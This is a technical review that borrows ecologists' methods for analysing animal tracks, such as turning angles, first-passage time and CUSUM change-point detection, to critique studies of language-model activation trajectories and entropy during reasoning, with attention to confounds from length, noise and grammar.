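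Biologists choose the window size based on what they know about the animal. *Collective search in ants* computes each point's directness over the ten recorded points before it and the ten after, to match the scale on which the ants meander. *Quantifying animal movement for caching foragers* uses the finest resolution available, because a cougar may leave a hidden kill to rest and return within one or two recorded positions, which are four hours apart. When nobody knows how long the behaviour lasts, researchers can repeat the calculation over a range of window sizes, a method Edelhoff and colleagues list as the multi-scale straightness index.

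Centring the window on the current token also delays a live monitor's alarm by half a window, because the model has not yet written the later tokens. A window that only looks back avoids this delay, but steps from before a change in behaviour dilute measurements of the new behaviour until they leave the window.

### TRACED: progress and stability

*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector of wrong answers, called TRACED, from one measure of displacement and one of curvature. TRACED follows the last layer's activation vector from token to token. Before measuring either quantity, it rescales the space so that a movement counts for more if it has a larger effect on the model's next-token scores. It then keeps only the eight directions in which the steps of correct traces vary most relative to those of incorrect ones.

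Progress is the distance from start to end divided by the number of tokens, which equals directness times mean step length. Stability means low average curvature. The curvature formula reduces to the length of the next step times sin θ, divided by the square of the current step's length, which differs from Menger's formula. On the nine-point track, progress is 3.04 in the straight half and 0.56 in the winding half, and curvature is 0.11 and 1.08, respectively.

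This curvature depends on scale, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as scale-invariant. Doubling every coordinate halves the curvature and doubles the progress. A trace with longer steps would therefore look both more progressive and more stable than a trace of the same shape with shorter steps, so the two features are not independent evidence about shape.

TRACED fits one two-dimensional Gaussian distribution to the progress and curvature of correct traces and another to those of incorrect traces, then compares how well each fits a new trace. The tests covered four models and six sets of questions: school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), theorems (TheoremQA), hard science (GPQA), social situations (Social IQA) and the morals of fables. No question had traces in both the fitting and test data. The tests compared TRACED with seven other methods: three scores based on output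 probabilities, two probes trained on activation vectors, and two earlier trajectory methods, one of which, Chain of Embedding, follows the path through the layers. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six sets for TRACED and three of the other methods.

| Model | TRACED | Linear probe, last token | Chain of Embedding | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
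| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

TRACED has the highest AUROC in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. In 11 of those, its lead over the runner-up is less than 0.01. Progress alone beats curvature alone in all 24, and the two together beat either one alone.

These are respectable results for two numbers per trace, but it is doubtful that those numbers measure progress in reasoning. The method chooses directions in which correct traces move more, so the finding that correct traces move more is partly a result of that choice. The choice cannot fully explain the results, because the method does only slightly worse without the eight directions. On GPQA, the area under its precision-recall curve (another measure of detection) falls from 0.661 to 0.624 for the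 DeepSeek model.

Length is a more serious worry, because Progress has the number of tokens in its denominator and none of the seven rival methods is a simple token count. Furuya and Tanimura got an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K from token count alone with a Qwen3 4B model, while TRACED scores 0.78 on the same benchmark with a close relative of that model. The samples differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but a claim about geometry needs a comparison with token count more than any other.

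#### The random-walk claim

Jiang and colleagues also offer a theory of why incorrect reasoning produces less displacement. They treat each step as a drift, which represents logic, plus random noise. For correct reasoning, they assume that the drift is much stronger than the noise and changes smoothly, and conclude that displacement grows in proportion to the number of tokens T. For incorrect reasoning, they assume that the drift vanishes and that each step is an independent Gaussian draw, equally likely to go in any direction. The expected dot product of two different steps is then zero, so the expected squared displacement is just the sum of the expected squared step lengths. That sum grows in proportion to T, so displacement grows as √T.

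The first derivation has a gap, because a track can drift smoothly and still curl round. If a track turns by one degree at each step, successive steps are almost perfectly aligned, but it is back at its start after 360 of them. The second derivation correctly shows how failed reasoning would spread if it were noise, but it assumes that failed reasoning is noise, which is what we would like to find out. The theory also uses 1 − cos θ as its curvature, which is not the quantity the detector measures.

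To test the claim, the researchers sampled 16 traces per question from the DeepSeek model, grouped them by length and plotted average displacement against length on logarithmic scales. The slope was 0.82 for correct traces and 0.53 for incorrect ones, compared with the predicted 1 and 0.5. A slope near 0.5 doesn't show that the steps are unrelated, because by Benhamou's formula any long correlated random walk has that slope. With an average cosine of 0.9, squared displacement would be about 19 times that of independent steps, but the slope would be the same.

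Each point on the plot also averages different traces of similar length. The slope shows that long correct traces end further from their start than short correct traces do. The plot doesn't track any single attempt over time, so it cannot show that a failing model makes progress for a while and then stalls. Longer traces may also come from different kinds of question.

TRACED also links geometry to what Jiang and colleagues call cognitive states within a trace. They assign every token to reflection, exploration or certainty, according to whether the model's scores for the next token most favour a word like "wait", "alternatively" or "therefore". Curvature rises most when the state changes from exploration to reflection, and displacement rises most when it changes from exploration to certainty. However, they derive the states from the same activation vectors that make up the track, in a space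 they rescaled to reflect those scores, so a change of state is already a movement in that space. They also don't test whether a bend can locate a change of strategy identified independently.

### Curvature and the steps of an argument

Zhou and colleagues' experiment on rewritten arguments comes closer to locating events because it compares curvature sentence by sentence. A high correlation means that two tracks bend sharply at the same stages of an argument. The pattern in Qwen3 0.6B held in all six models. Curvature correlations were 0.46 to 0.58 for arguments with the same logic and at most 0.17 for those with a shared topic or language. Step directions agreed far less, with an average cosine of 0.15 to 0.19 for the same logic and 0.06 to 0.09 otherwise.

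So curvature can follow the structure of a text, at least at the scale of a sentence, but it is less certain that it follows the logic. In the example arguments that Zhou and colleagues print, conclusions cite their premises by number, and the numbers are the same in every topic and language. For example, the sixth sentence refers to "[1] and [5]" whether it is about thunderclouds or bank loans. Texts with the same logic therefore share some of the same text in the same places.

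A shared pattern of long and short sentences could have a similar effect. A short sentence's position is averaged over fewer tokens, so it is noisier, which tends to lengthen the steps on either side and lower the curvature. Shuffling the sentences would destroy the agreement under either explanation. Zhou and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by removing the numbers and checking whether step length alone correlates just as well. Because the models only read finished arguments, even a clear result would not show whether the trajectory curves when a model abandons one approach for another.

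## Removing the effects of length, noise and grammar

A descriptor can change even when the language model stays in the same behavioral mode. Longer traces are less direct, noisier traces turn more sharply, and sentence endings also affect descriptors. To measure these effects, researchers compute the descriptor on a null model, a process that contains no change of mode. The descriptor's value can count as evidence of a mode only if it differs from the null model's value.

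### What descriptors do when nothing changes

In a random walk of T steps, each of length l and in a direction unrelated to the others, the dot products of different steps average zero, as in Jiang and colleagues' theory of incorrect reasoning. The typical distance from start to end is therefore l√T. Dividing this by the path length, Tl, gives a directness of about 1/√T, which is 0.10 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. A model that wrote four times as much would halve its directness without reasoning any differently. Steps of uneven length or a tendency to keep going straight raise these values, but a long walk's directness still falls as 1/√T, according to Benhamou's formula.

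A similar calculation gives the average cosine of −0.5 for positions that scatter independently around a fixed point. Each position is that point plus an independent random displacement e. Two successive steps are eₜ − eₜ₋₁ and eₜ₊₁ − eₜ, so eₜ appears in both with opposite signs. If s² is the average squared length of a displacement, the dot product of the two steps averages −s² and the squared length of each step averages 2s². The cosine is therefore about −1/2, a turn of 120 degrees. The track's directness is about 1/T, because the start and end are, on average, only as far apart as two successive positions.

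A more realistic track keeps part of its displacement from one position to the next. In a first-order autoregressive process, each displacement is r times the previous one plus fresh noise, so displacements k positions apart have an average dot product of rᵏs². Multiplying out the two steps gives

s² × (r − 1 − r² + r) = −(1 − r)² s².

The average squared step is 2(1 − r)s², so the cosine between consecutive steps is −(1 − r)/2. With r = 0.8, the cosine is −0.10. Recording only every tenth position replaces r with 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, and the cosine becomes −0.45. Two researchers who record the same text at different strides could therefore disagree about how sharply the trajectory turns, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

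| Process without any change of mode | Cosine | Turning angle | Directness, 100 steps | Directness, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0 | 90° | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Independent scatter around a point | −0.50 | 120° | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| Autoregressive, r = 0.8 | −0.10 | 96° | 0.022 | 0.0056 |
| The same process, every tenth position | −0.45 | 117° | 0.011 | 0.0026 |

If the noise spreads over thousands of dimensions, nearly every turn and every track lies close to these values.

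These angles overlap with ones that researchers have interpreted as reasoning. *A*-Thought-V2* (2026) groups the steps of a model's reasoning by turning angle and looks for typical words in each group. It labels turns of 90 to 120 degrees as checking or revision, and turns of 120 to 150 degrees as reinterpretation or correction. Together these make up 42 percent of the steps. Words such as "wait" and "however" appear at the larger angles, and "hence" and "compute" at the smaller ones, so the angle may carry some information. But scatter alone produces a turn of 120 degrees, so a turn of that size isn't evidence of revision unless we know what angle the same model produces when it isn't revising.

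### Noise that looks like turning back

Ecologists found the same problem with GPS tracking collars. In *GPS Measurement Error Gives Rise to Spurious 180° Turning Angles*, Hurford (2009) recorded the position of a collar for a month while it hung from a rope between two iron stakes. The 421 recorded positions differed slightly because of measurement error, and the most common turning angle between them was 180 degrees. If an error puts one position too far north, the positions before and after it probably lie to its south, so the collar seems to go north and come back.

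Hurford tracked a wolf in and around Banff National Park, with a fix every 15 minutes, and it also seemed to reverse direction more often than it did anything else. Restricting the data to the more accurate fixes made no difference, but keeping only steps longer than 20 metres removed the pattern. That filter would also discard real reversals by a wolf that was moving very little, so its effect doesn't prove that the reversals were false. Hurford concludes only that measurement error remains a likely cause.

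Hurford points out that location error alone can create two apparent modes. Suppose an animal travels in a straight line at varying speed. If it covers a distance D between fixes and s² is the average squared error, the cosine of the measured turn is about (D² − s²)/(D² + 2s²). This is 0.73 when D is three times s and −0.42 when D is a third of s. A two-state model fitted to such a track would separate fast, straight movement from slow movement full of reversals, even though only the animal's speed changed. Ecologists expect the same pattern from an animal that switches between travelling and foraging.

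How badly this affects a fitted model varies from case to case. In *Recording fine‐scale movement of ground beetles by two methods*, Růžičková and Elek (2021) laid out artificial beetle tracks with a measuring tape and compass, then recorded the same points by GPS. The GPS added 1.9 metres to the average step and misjudged its direction by 31 degrees on average, with the largest errors on short steps. Even so, the share of steps that a two-state hidden Markov model assigned to random walking was only about 9 percent lower with GPS, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the model may still have labelled individual steps differently, and the comparison used only six track designs.

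Activation vectors have no such recording error, but the part of each vector that depends on the current word can act like noise. Some evidence of this comes from Barenholtz, who compared the direction of a line fitted to the vectors for three words in GPT-2's sixth layer with the step to the next word. The absolute value of the cosine averaged 0.44, far above chance, which Barenholtz took as a sign of continuity.

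But the line and the next step share the third word's vector, just as two successive steps share a position. For independent scatter, the expected cosine is −0.50, and taking the absolute value removes the minus sign. For a line through five words, the scatter model gives −0.45, and Barenholtz measured 0.39. The measured value drops to 0.10 one word further on, where the line and the step share no word. These numbers seem to fit scatter around a slowly moving point much better than movement in a steady direction. In the final layer, however, the value stays at 0.54 up to three words ahead. A few dominant coordinates could produce that, since unrelated directions in three dimensions average an absolute cosine of 0.50. Barenholtz's deviation measure can still predict reading times, but it may be measuring how unusual a word's position is rather than how far the model has departed from its course.

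### Directness, length and difficulty

Gjølbye and colleagues have done the most careful work on length. They tested whether a reasoning model's track changes shape on harder problems or only gets longer. They compared each of six reasoning models with the closest ordinary instruction-following model, such as DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two of the six share a comparison model. Each model attempted 500 problems each in competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once), usually five times per problem.

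To put difficulty on one scale within each subject, the researchers fitted results from 32 models with a Rasch model, which assumes that the probability of success depends only on a model's ability minus the problem's difficulty. The resulting scale correlated moderately with outside ratings (0.42 to 0.56).

They averaged directness over the attempts at each problem and fitted, for each model and layer,

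directness = a + b × log N + residual,

where N is the average number of tokens in the reasoning. The residual is how much more or less direct a problem's tracks are than the fitted line predicts for their length. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the residual and difficulty.

The correction reversed the result on the programming problems. Before the correction, the reasoning models had much less direct tracks on harder problems, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. Afterwards, they had more direct tracks on harder problems, with a median correlation of +0.41. All six models showed this reversal. Results were weaker in the other subjects.

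| Problems | Reasoning models, after correction | Baselines, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

In mathematics, little of the effect remained in either group. Satisfiability showed an effect, but it seems unrelated to training a model to reason. Curvature variability gave a similar result for programming (−0.52 for the reasoning models against −0.02 for the others), so the reasoning models' tracks bent more evenly on harder problems. In satisfiability, the value was −0.07 for both groups.

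The programming result held under several checks. The median correlation had the same sign at all five recorded layers, and the association appeared among correct attempts (+0.40) and more weakly among incorrect ones (+0.10). The baselines do not mark where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, but the result held under different ways of choosing that boundary. The real correlations also fell in the tails of the distribution produced by shuffling difficulty values among problems, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. The shuffling test cannot rule out an effect of length, because it also breaks the connection between difficulty and length.

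Gjølbye and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on the direction in activation space that best predicts difficulty. In one 7B reasoning model, they removed directions until a linear probe could no longer predict difficulty, and the corrected correlation for programming went from 0.4829 to 0.4828. They conclude that the geometry does not depend on the difficulty signal a linear probe can detect. That may be right, but they removed directions in only three iterations, in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Removing a few directions hardly changes the distances used to compute directness unless those directions account for much of the movement, so the test was unlikely to show a change in the correlation.

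Two other findings matter more for detecting a change of mode. The corrected correlation for programming was already present in the first tenth of the reasoning and changed by less than 0.05 after that. About 80 percent of the variation in the 7B model's directness was between problems, so a detector using this measure could pick up differences between problems instead of differences in behaviour. Both findings suggest a lasting property of how a model handles a given problem rather than an event in the middle of an attempt.

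#### The form of the correction

Subtracting a straight line in log N correctly removes the effect of length only if directness falls linearly with log N, and for a random walk it does not. Random walks of 100, 400 and 1,600 steps have a directness of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025. A straight line fitted to these values against log N predicts 0.096, 0.058 and 0.021. After correction, the longest walk therefore seems more direct than the middle one, by 0.012, though all three follow the same rule. Hard problems tend to produce the longest traces, so this error could produce a positive correlation between corrected directness and difficulty. A check only for a steady rise or fall of the residuals with length might miss the error, because the residuals are high at both ends.

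Gjølbye and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other corrections and measured the rank correlation between each set of results and those from the main correction. For directness, a regression on 1/√N agreed almost perfectly with the main correction (0.96). This is the correct form for a random walk, so the error in the example cannot explain much. But a regression of log directness on log N, which suits any power law, showed no agreement (−0.003), and comparing problems within bins of similar length gave −0.62. A trace that hovers around a point has a directness of 1/N, and both the main correction and the regression on 1/√N would make the longest such traces look too direct. Gjølbye and colleagues say that the gap between reasoning models and baselines remains under all four corrections, though its size varies. Even so, the +0.41 is far less secure than its consistency across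 six models makes it look.

They consider curvature variability the steadier measure because its results kept much the same order under the other corrections (0.96, 0.95 and 0.50). But the median effect for reasoning models on programming shrank from about −0.50 to −0.46, −0.25 and finally −0.02 with length bins, which assume the least about the form of the relationship with length. Curvature variability was still moderately associated with length after the main correction. It seems quite possible that much of the apparent effect came from length that the regression failed to remove.

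### When length is part of the signal

Correcting for length may also remove the effect the researcher hopes to find. A model that tries three approaches writes more than one that finds the answer at once, so the change of strategy itself makes the trace longer.

Suppose that attempts without a change of strategy take 100 steps and have a directness of 0.20, while attempts with a change take 400 steps and have a directness of 0.05. Random walks of those lengths would have a directness of 0.10 and 0.05, so the first group is twice as direct as a random walk and the second is no more direct than one. A regression on log length would leave no difference between the groups, because a correction fitted to the data removes everything that varies with length. Dividing each value by the random walk's value removes only the mechanical effect of length, so it preserves the difference, giving 2 and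 1.

Correcting for length can also create an association. Difficulty and wandering both make a trace longer, so among traces of equal length, those on harder problems must have wandered less. Harder problems would then show more direct tracks after correction even if difficulty had no effect on how a model moves. Gjølbye and colleagues found this kind of reversal. Their data don't show that this selection effect caused it, but a causal reading of the +0.41 would have to rule that out.

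One way to control for length is to sample many attempts at one problem, pair each attempt that changes strategy with one that does not and is within, say, five percent of its length, and compare their descriptors. This requires no assumption about how directness falls with length, and using one problem at a time holds difficulty constant. However, many attempts will have no match, and those that do may be atypical, such as an attempt where the change of strategy happened to be quick. If the paired and unpaired results disagree, it is better to report both than to choose one.

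Using windows of a fixed number of tokens to detect a change within a trace removes most of the effect of length, but not all of it, because the text before the window keeps growing. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 27B sequences of words produced by random walks on a hidden grid. They then measured five-word test sequences placed either early or late. In the middle layers, the trajectories of the late sequences were straighter by 0.75 standard deviations. By then the model had learned the grid and could predict the next word better. A window near the end of a reasoning trace may likewise be straighter than one near the start even if the strategy has not changed, so windows should be compared with others at a similar position.

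### Curvature at the ends of sentences

Grammar affects the track too. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) ran Qwen3 4B on English stories and took one activation vector per word from the last layer. They defined curvature as one minus the cosine of the turning angle. Curvature rose just before the end of a sentence, fell to its lowest value at the last word and then recovered. The stories contained no problem to solve and no strategy to change, so a detector that looked for peaks or dips in curvature would have falsely flagged ordinary sentence endings.

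He and colleagues first predicted curvature from three measures of a word's difficulty: the grammatical links still open at that word, the effort of closing them, and how badly the word fitted the preceding ones in meaning. Adding whether the word ended a sentence improved the prediction a lot, so difficulty alone did not explain the effect of sentence endings. The same addition did little to improve predictions of the model's surprisal at the next word, so controlling for output probabilities would not remove the effect.

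He and colleagues interpret the dip as the track straightening when a sentence ends. They also found that the language model's vector changes most at the first word of the next sentence, and under the scatter model this change could produce the dip without any straightening. If positions scatter independently, but that first word is also shifted in a new direction by twice the typical displacement, the cosine at the last word rises from −0.50 to −0.29, so curvature falls from 1.50 to 1.29. The full stop may also contribute, since the researchers averaged its vector into that of the last word.

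Their experiment tested the ends of sentences in one model and one language, so it doesn't settle whether boundaries between clauses or between words have a similar effect. Barenholtz's results hint that clause boundaries may, because the predictable words that departed furthest from the fitted line included many cases of "and", "as" and "that", which often open a new clause. Uncertainty about the next word explains little of the variation in curvature. In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) found a correlation of about 0.15 at best between next-token entropy and the average curvature over the preceding few tokens. That accounts for about two percent of the variance in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, so grammar could still explain much of the rest.

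Layout also affects how straight the track is. When Hosseini and colleagues gave the model a series of questions with answers, the track through the fixed characters between question and answer became straighter with every example. In a task of naming capital cities, the track through the answers did not change. A reasoning model that works through "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3" could therefore show a straighter track because of the repeated format.

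Modes of reasoning differ in their grammar. If a model checks its work in eight-word sentences and calculates in 24-word sentences, checking contains three times as many sentence ends per hundred words, and its average curvature will differ for that reason alone. One remedy is to compare words at the same position, such as the fifth word of a sentence in each mode. Another is to estimate from ordinary prose how much curvature depends on punctuation, clause openings and distance from the end of the sentence, and subtract the estimated effect before looking for modes.

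### Null models to run

A convincing result would have to pass at least three tests, because no single null model covers length, noise and grammar together. Each test requires repeating the full analysis on the artificial or altered data.

1. **Matched random walks.** *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) gives a recipe for paths through a model's layers that works equally well along the text. Keep the length of every step, replace its direction with a random one, and recompute the descriptor for 1,000 such walks. The real value should lie outside nearly all of them. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of how to compress tokens, shows what this can reveal. In two small models the tracks needed only 13 and 15 dimensions to capture 99 percent of their variance, but matched random walks needed only 15 and 18. In Llama 3.1 8B the real track needed 83 and the random walks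 51, so there the null model did not explain the result.

A random walk has an average cosine of zero, so any track with noise from word to word will differ from it. An autoregressive null model is a stricter test. One estimates the model's coefficient r as 1 + 2 × the cosine at a stride of one token, then uses r to predict the cosine at longer strides. Under this model, a track with a cosine of −0.10 at one token should have a cosine of −0.45 at ten. If it does, the turning angles give no evidence of anything beyond noise that fades.

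2. **Shuffled sentences.** The cheap version shuffles the recorded positions. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) did this to a classifier that recognised "garden path" sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation, from their tracks. Its accuracy on new sentences fell to about 56 percent, little better than guessing. So the order of the positions mattered to the classifier. But shuffling any set of positions pushes the average cosine to −0.50, whatever they represent, and a difference from shuffled positions shows only that neighbouring positions are related.

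A more informative test is to shuffle the sentences of a reasoning trace as text, have the model read both the original and the shuffled version, and record a new track for each. Shuffling keeps the words, punctuation and sentence lengths but destroys the argument. If sentences that begin with "Alternatively" stand out as much in the shuffled version, the descriptor is responding to the sentences themselves rather than to a change in the course of the reasoning.

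3. **Text with no reasoning in it.** Have the same model write descriptions, stories and lists as long as its reasoning traces, recorded at the same layer and stride. Some of them should contain short sentences, repeated headings and words like "wait" in the mouths of characters. The number of changes of strategy that a detector reports in this material, per thousand tokens, is its false alarm rate for ordinary writing. A threshold chosen on reasoning traces alone leaves that rate unknown.

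## Finding the points where a track changes

The simplest way to divide a track is to look for change points, the positions at which its statistical properties change. This assumes only that something changed, so a researcher doesn't need to know how many modes there are or whether the animal ever returns to an earlier one. However, as Edelhoff and colleagues point out, many of these methods return only the change points, and it is often hard to tell afterwards which behaviour a segment represents.

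### First-passage time

First-passage time is the time an animal takes to cross a circle of a given radius centred on a point on its track. A bird flying straight at 40 kilometres an hour crosses a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres in 15 minutes. If it also spends two hours searching for food inside the circle, the crossing takes two and a quarter hours. First-passage time rises when an animal slows down or turns more.

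Ecologists often begin by interpolating the track so its positions are equally spaced along the path. *Hooded seal Cystophora cristata foraging areas in the Northeast Atlantic Ocean* explains that a tag that records at fixed times produces more positions where the animal is slow, which would bias the result. The ecologists then draw a circle around each position, follow the track forwards and backwards until it first leaves the circle, and add the times taken in each direction.

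The result depends heavily on the radius, and Fauchald and Tveraa proposed a way to choose it in 2003. Their method takes the logarithm of the first-passage time at every position, calculates the variance of these values, and repeats this for many radii (R Documentation, *Computation of the First Passage Time From Trajectories*). The variance peaks when the circle is about as large as the area the animal searched, because circles that contain a search then differ most from the rest (*Inferring detailed space use from movement paths*). In the example, the search makes the crossing nine times as long. With a radius of 50 kilometres, straight flight takes 2.5 hours and a flight with the search takes 4.5, which is less than twice as long. A very small circle contains only part of the search.

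The last step is to split the series of first-passage times at the chosen radius into segments. Sommerfeld, Kato and colleagues (2013) did this for 50 foraging trips by 26 masked boobies in *Foraging Parameters Influencing the Detection and Interpretation of Area-Restricted Search Behaviour*. They tried radii from 0.1 to 25 kilometres, divided each trip into segments, and classified those with long first-passage times as searching, which gave 57 search zones. The birds also carried depth and acceleration loggers, which showed that in 11 of the zones they had spent more than 70 percent of the time resting on the water. The change points in those trips may well be real, since the birds did stop travelling, but the "searching" label was wrong for those 11 zones.

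Short events are hard to find. In the simulations in *Quantifying search effort of moving animals at several spatial scales*, the method could detect a search in tracks with Argos satellite errors only if the search contained at least 13 positions, or seven after a filter had removed implausible speeds.

First-passage time requires only distances, so one can compute it for a language model, but it behaves differently in thousands of dimensions. In the autoregressive null model, where each position keeps a fraction r of the previous displacement, the distance between two positions k steps apart is almost exactly s√(2(1 − rᵏ)), where s is the typical displacement. With r = 0.8, a circle of radius s around any position contains only the three steps on either side, while a circle of radius 1.5s contains the whole trace. First-passage time is therefore almost constant as long as nothing changes.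 That should make changes easy to see, but a change in word-to-word noise would be just as visible as a change in reasoning.

### Behavioural change point analysis

Gurarie, Andrews and Laidre published behavioural change point analysis in 2009 for animals whose positions arrive at irregular intervals. Gurarie (2013) sets out the procedure in *Behavioral Change Point Analysis in R*:

1. Turn the track into a series of single numbers. A common choice is persistence velocity, which is speed times the cosine of the turning angle. It is high when the animal moves fast and straight, and negative when it doubles back.
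2. Take a window of, say, 50 observations and try every possible break in it. For each break, estimate the mean, the standard deviation and the autocorrelation (how long the series remembers its past values) on both sides. Keep the break that makes the data most probable.
3. Compare eight explanations of that break: none of the three quantities changed, one did, two did, or all three did. A score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters picks the winner, which is often "none".
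4. Move the window along by one observation and repeat.
5. Keep the breaks that enough windows selected, and merge those that lie close together.

Gurarie tested the central steps on a simulated series of 1,000 values in which the mean fell from 5 to 3 and the standard deviation from 2 to 1 after time 500. Using only 100 of those values, sampled at irregular times, the method placed the break at 482 and correctly identified a change in the mean and standard deviation but not in the autocorrelation. In another simulation, only the autocorrelation changed, which is much harder to see by eye, and the method again correctly identified what had changed.

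The results depend on the window size and the penalty strength. Larger windows are more robust but coarser, and smaller ones are more likely to produce spurious breaks. Agreement between windows on a break is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data and a single chance fluctuation can be selected as the break in many of them. Gurarie calls the method an "exploratory tool" that describes behaviour without explaining it.

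Persistence velocity is a poor choice for a language model's track. Turning angles in thousands of dimensions hardly vary under the null models, so multiplying speed by the cosine of the angle gives little more than a rescaled step length. The rest of the procedure works with any series of numbers, including a descriptor that has already passed the tests for length and grammar.

Ecologists prefer change points to recurring states when they want to date an event. Edelhoff and colleagues recommend them for finding the start of a migration. They simulated a year of hourly positions for an animal and applied behavioural change point analysis to its squared distance from the starting point. This separated the periods in the two seasonal ranges from the journeys between them. *Detecting changes in the annual movements of terrestrial migratory species* combines first-passage time with segmentation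 to date the spring migration of caribou. A model with recurring states is better for learning how often an animal alternates between rest and activity, or what makes it switch. By the same logic, change points are better suited to a language model that gives up for good than to one that keeps alternating between calculating and checking.

### The CUSUM rule

Both methods work on a track that has already been recorded. First-passage time at a position depends on when the animal later leaves the circle around it, and *Acoustic evaluation of behavioral states predicted from GPS tracking*, a study of fishing bats, could not compute it for 99 positions too close to the beginning or end of a trip. A monitor that has to raise an alarm while a language model is still writing can use only the text so far. The classic method for detecting a change as data arrive is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which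 E. S. Page published in 1954.

CUSUM needs two probability distributions, f₀ for observations before the change and f₁ for observations after it. The evidence from each new observation xᵢ is its log-likelihood ratio,

Zᵢ = log(f₁(xᵢ) / f₀(xᵢ)),

which is positive when the observation is more probable after the change than before it. The rule adds up this evidence but never lets the sum fall below zero:

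S₀ = 0, Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ).

It raises an alarm at the first step where Sᵢ reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the entropy of a model's answer has a normal distribution with mean 1.0 while the model is exploring and mean 0.3 once it has settled, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both cases. The log-likelihood ratio works out as Z = 5.06 − 7.78x, which is zero at an entropy of 0.65, halfway between the means. Each step before the change lowers the sum by 2.7 on average, unless it is already at zero, and each step after the change raises it by 2.7. In this short series the change comes after the third step:

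| Step | Entropy | Z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 8.2 |

With h = 6.9, the alarm comes at step 6, the third step after the change. The last step at which the sum was zero also gives an estimate of when the change happened, which here is correctly between steps 3 and 4. Without the reset, a hundred steps of exploring would push the sum down to about −270, and it would take about a hundred confident steps to bring it back up. The reset also erases short-lived evidence, so the rule suits lasting changes better than brief events such as the entropy spikes that may mark a new approach.

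If the observations are independent and f₀ is correct, the average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ steps, which is about 1,000 for h = 6.9. If the waiting times are also roughly exponential, as many as one trace in ten could still have a false alarm within its first 100 steps. Under these assumptions, doubling h to 13.8 raises the lower bound on the average to about a million steps and increases the detection delay only from about three steps to five.

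### Entropy while a model reasons

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied CUSUM to three reasoning models: a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B. They interrupted each model every 128 tokens and added a prompt such as "The answer is" to make it give an answer. They then averaged the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the answer's tokens. This gives one number per step, so the study tests change-point detection but not geometry.

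On 100 problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic, they report that entropy starts high and then drops abruptly to a low level. They call these two phases the uncertainty region and the confidence region. In the averaged curves for Qwen3 4B, accuracy rises from below 20 percent to above 60 percent at the same point. The drop in entropy comes 30 to 34 percent of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52 to 56 percent on hard ones, depending on the model. Traces in which it came later were less likely to end in a correct answer (correlations of −0.26 to −0.45).

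The practical use is early stopping. Once CUSUM signals that a model has settled, the system ends the reasoning and takes the current answer. Xu and colleagues compared this with DEER, which stops at the first sufficiently confident answer, and Dynasor, which stops when the same answer keeps recurring. The tests used two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. These are averages over the three models and three sets:

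| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per trace | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 64.3% | 13,814 | |
| CUSUM | 63.1% | 12,413 | 10.1% |
| DEER | 59.8% | 12,558 | 9.1% |
| Dynasor | 58.7% | 12,608 | 8.7% |

CUSUM saves slightly more tokens than the other methods and loses much less accuracy. (Xu and colleagues give its saving as 11.1 percent, but their token counts work out to 10.1 percent.) This is good reason to accumulate evidence over many steps instead of trusting a single confident answer. It is much weaker evidence for two phases, because a rule that requires entropy to stay low would also work if entropy had fallen gradually. The comparison doesn't include a plain moving average of entropy, which would have been a useful baseline.

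The alarm detects that the model has become confident, but the model could have solved the problem, made a mistake or settled for a guess. CUSUM also stopped the reasoning early in the 7B model's traces that settled on a wrong answer, cutting their average length from 19,210 tokens to 15,285.

### How alignment can create a step

The claim of an abrupt change rests mainly on averaged curves. Because traces differ in length, Xu and colleagues aligned them at the point where each one's entropy fell most sharply, stretched them to a common scale and averaged them. This procedure can produce a sharp step even when the traces contain no real transition.

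Lining up traces at their steepest fall can make a gradual decline look like a sudden drop. For example, entropy might change at each of 100 steps by −0.025 plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, in arbitrary units. All the steps follow the same rule. But the lowest of the 100 random amounts is about −2.5 on average, so the other 99 average about +0.025, which cancels the drift. If we line up many such traces at their steepest fall, their average is flat, drops by about 2.5 in a single step, and is flat again. That drop is as large as the average decline over all 100 steps.

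The jump in accuracy at the same point could also be an artifact, even though the alignment didn't use accuracy. If lower entropy is correlated with better answers, any artificial step in entropy will come with a step in accuracy.

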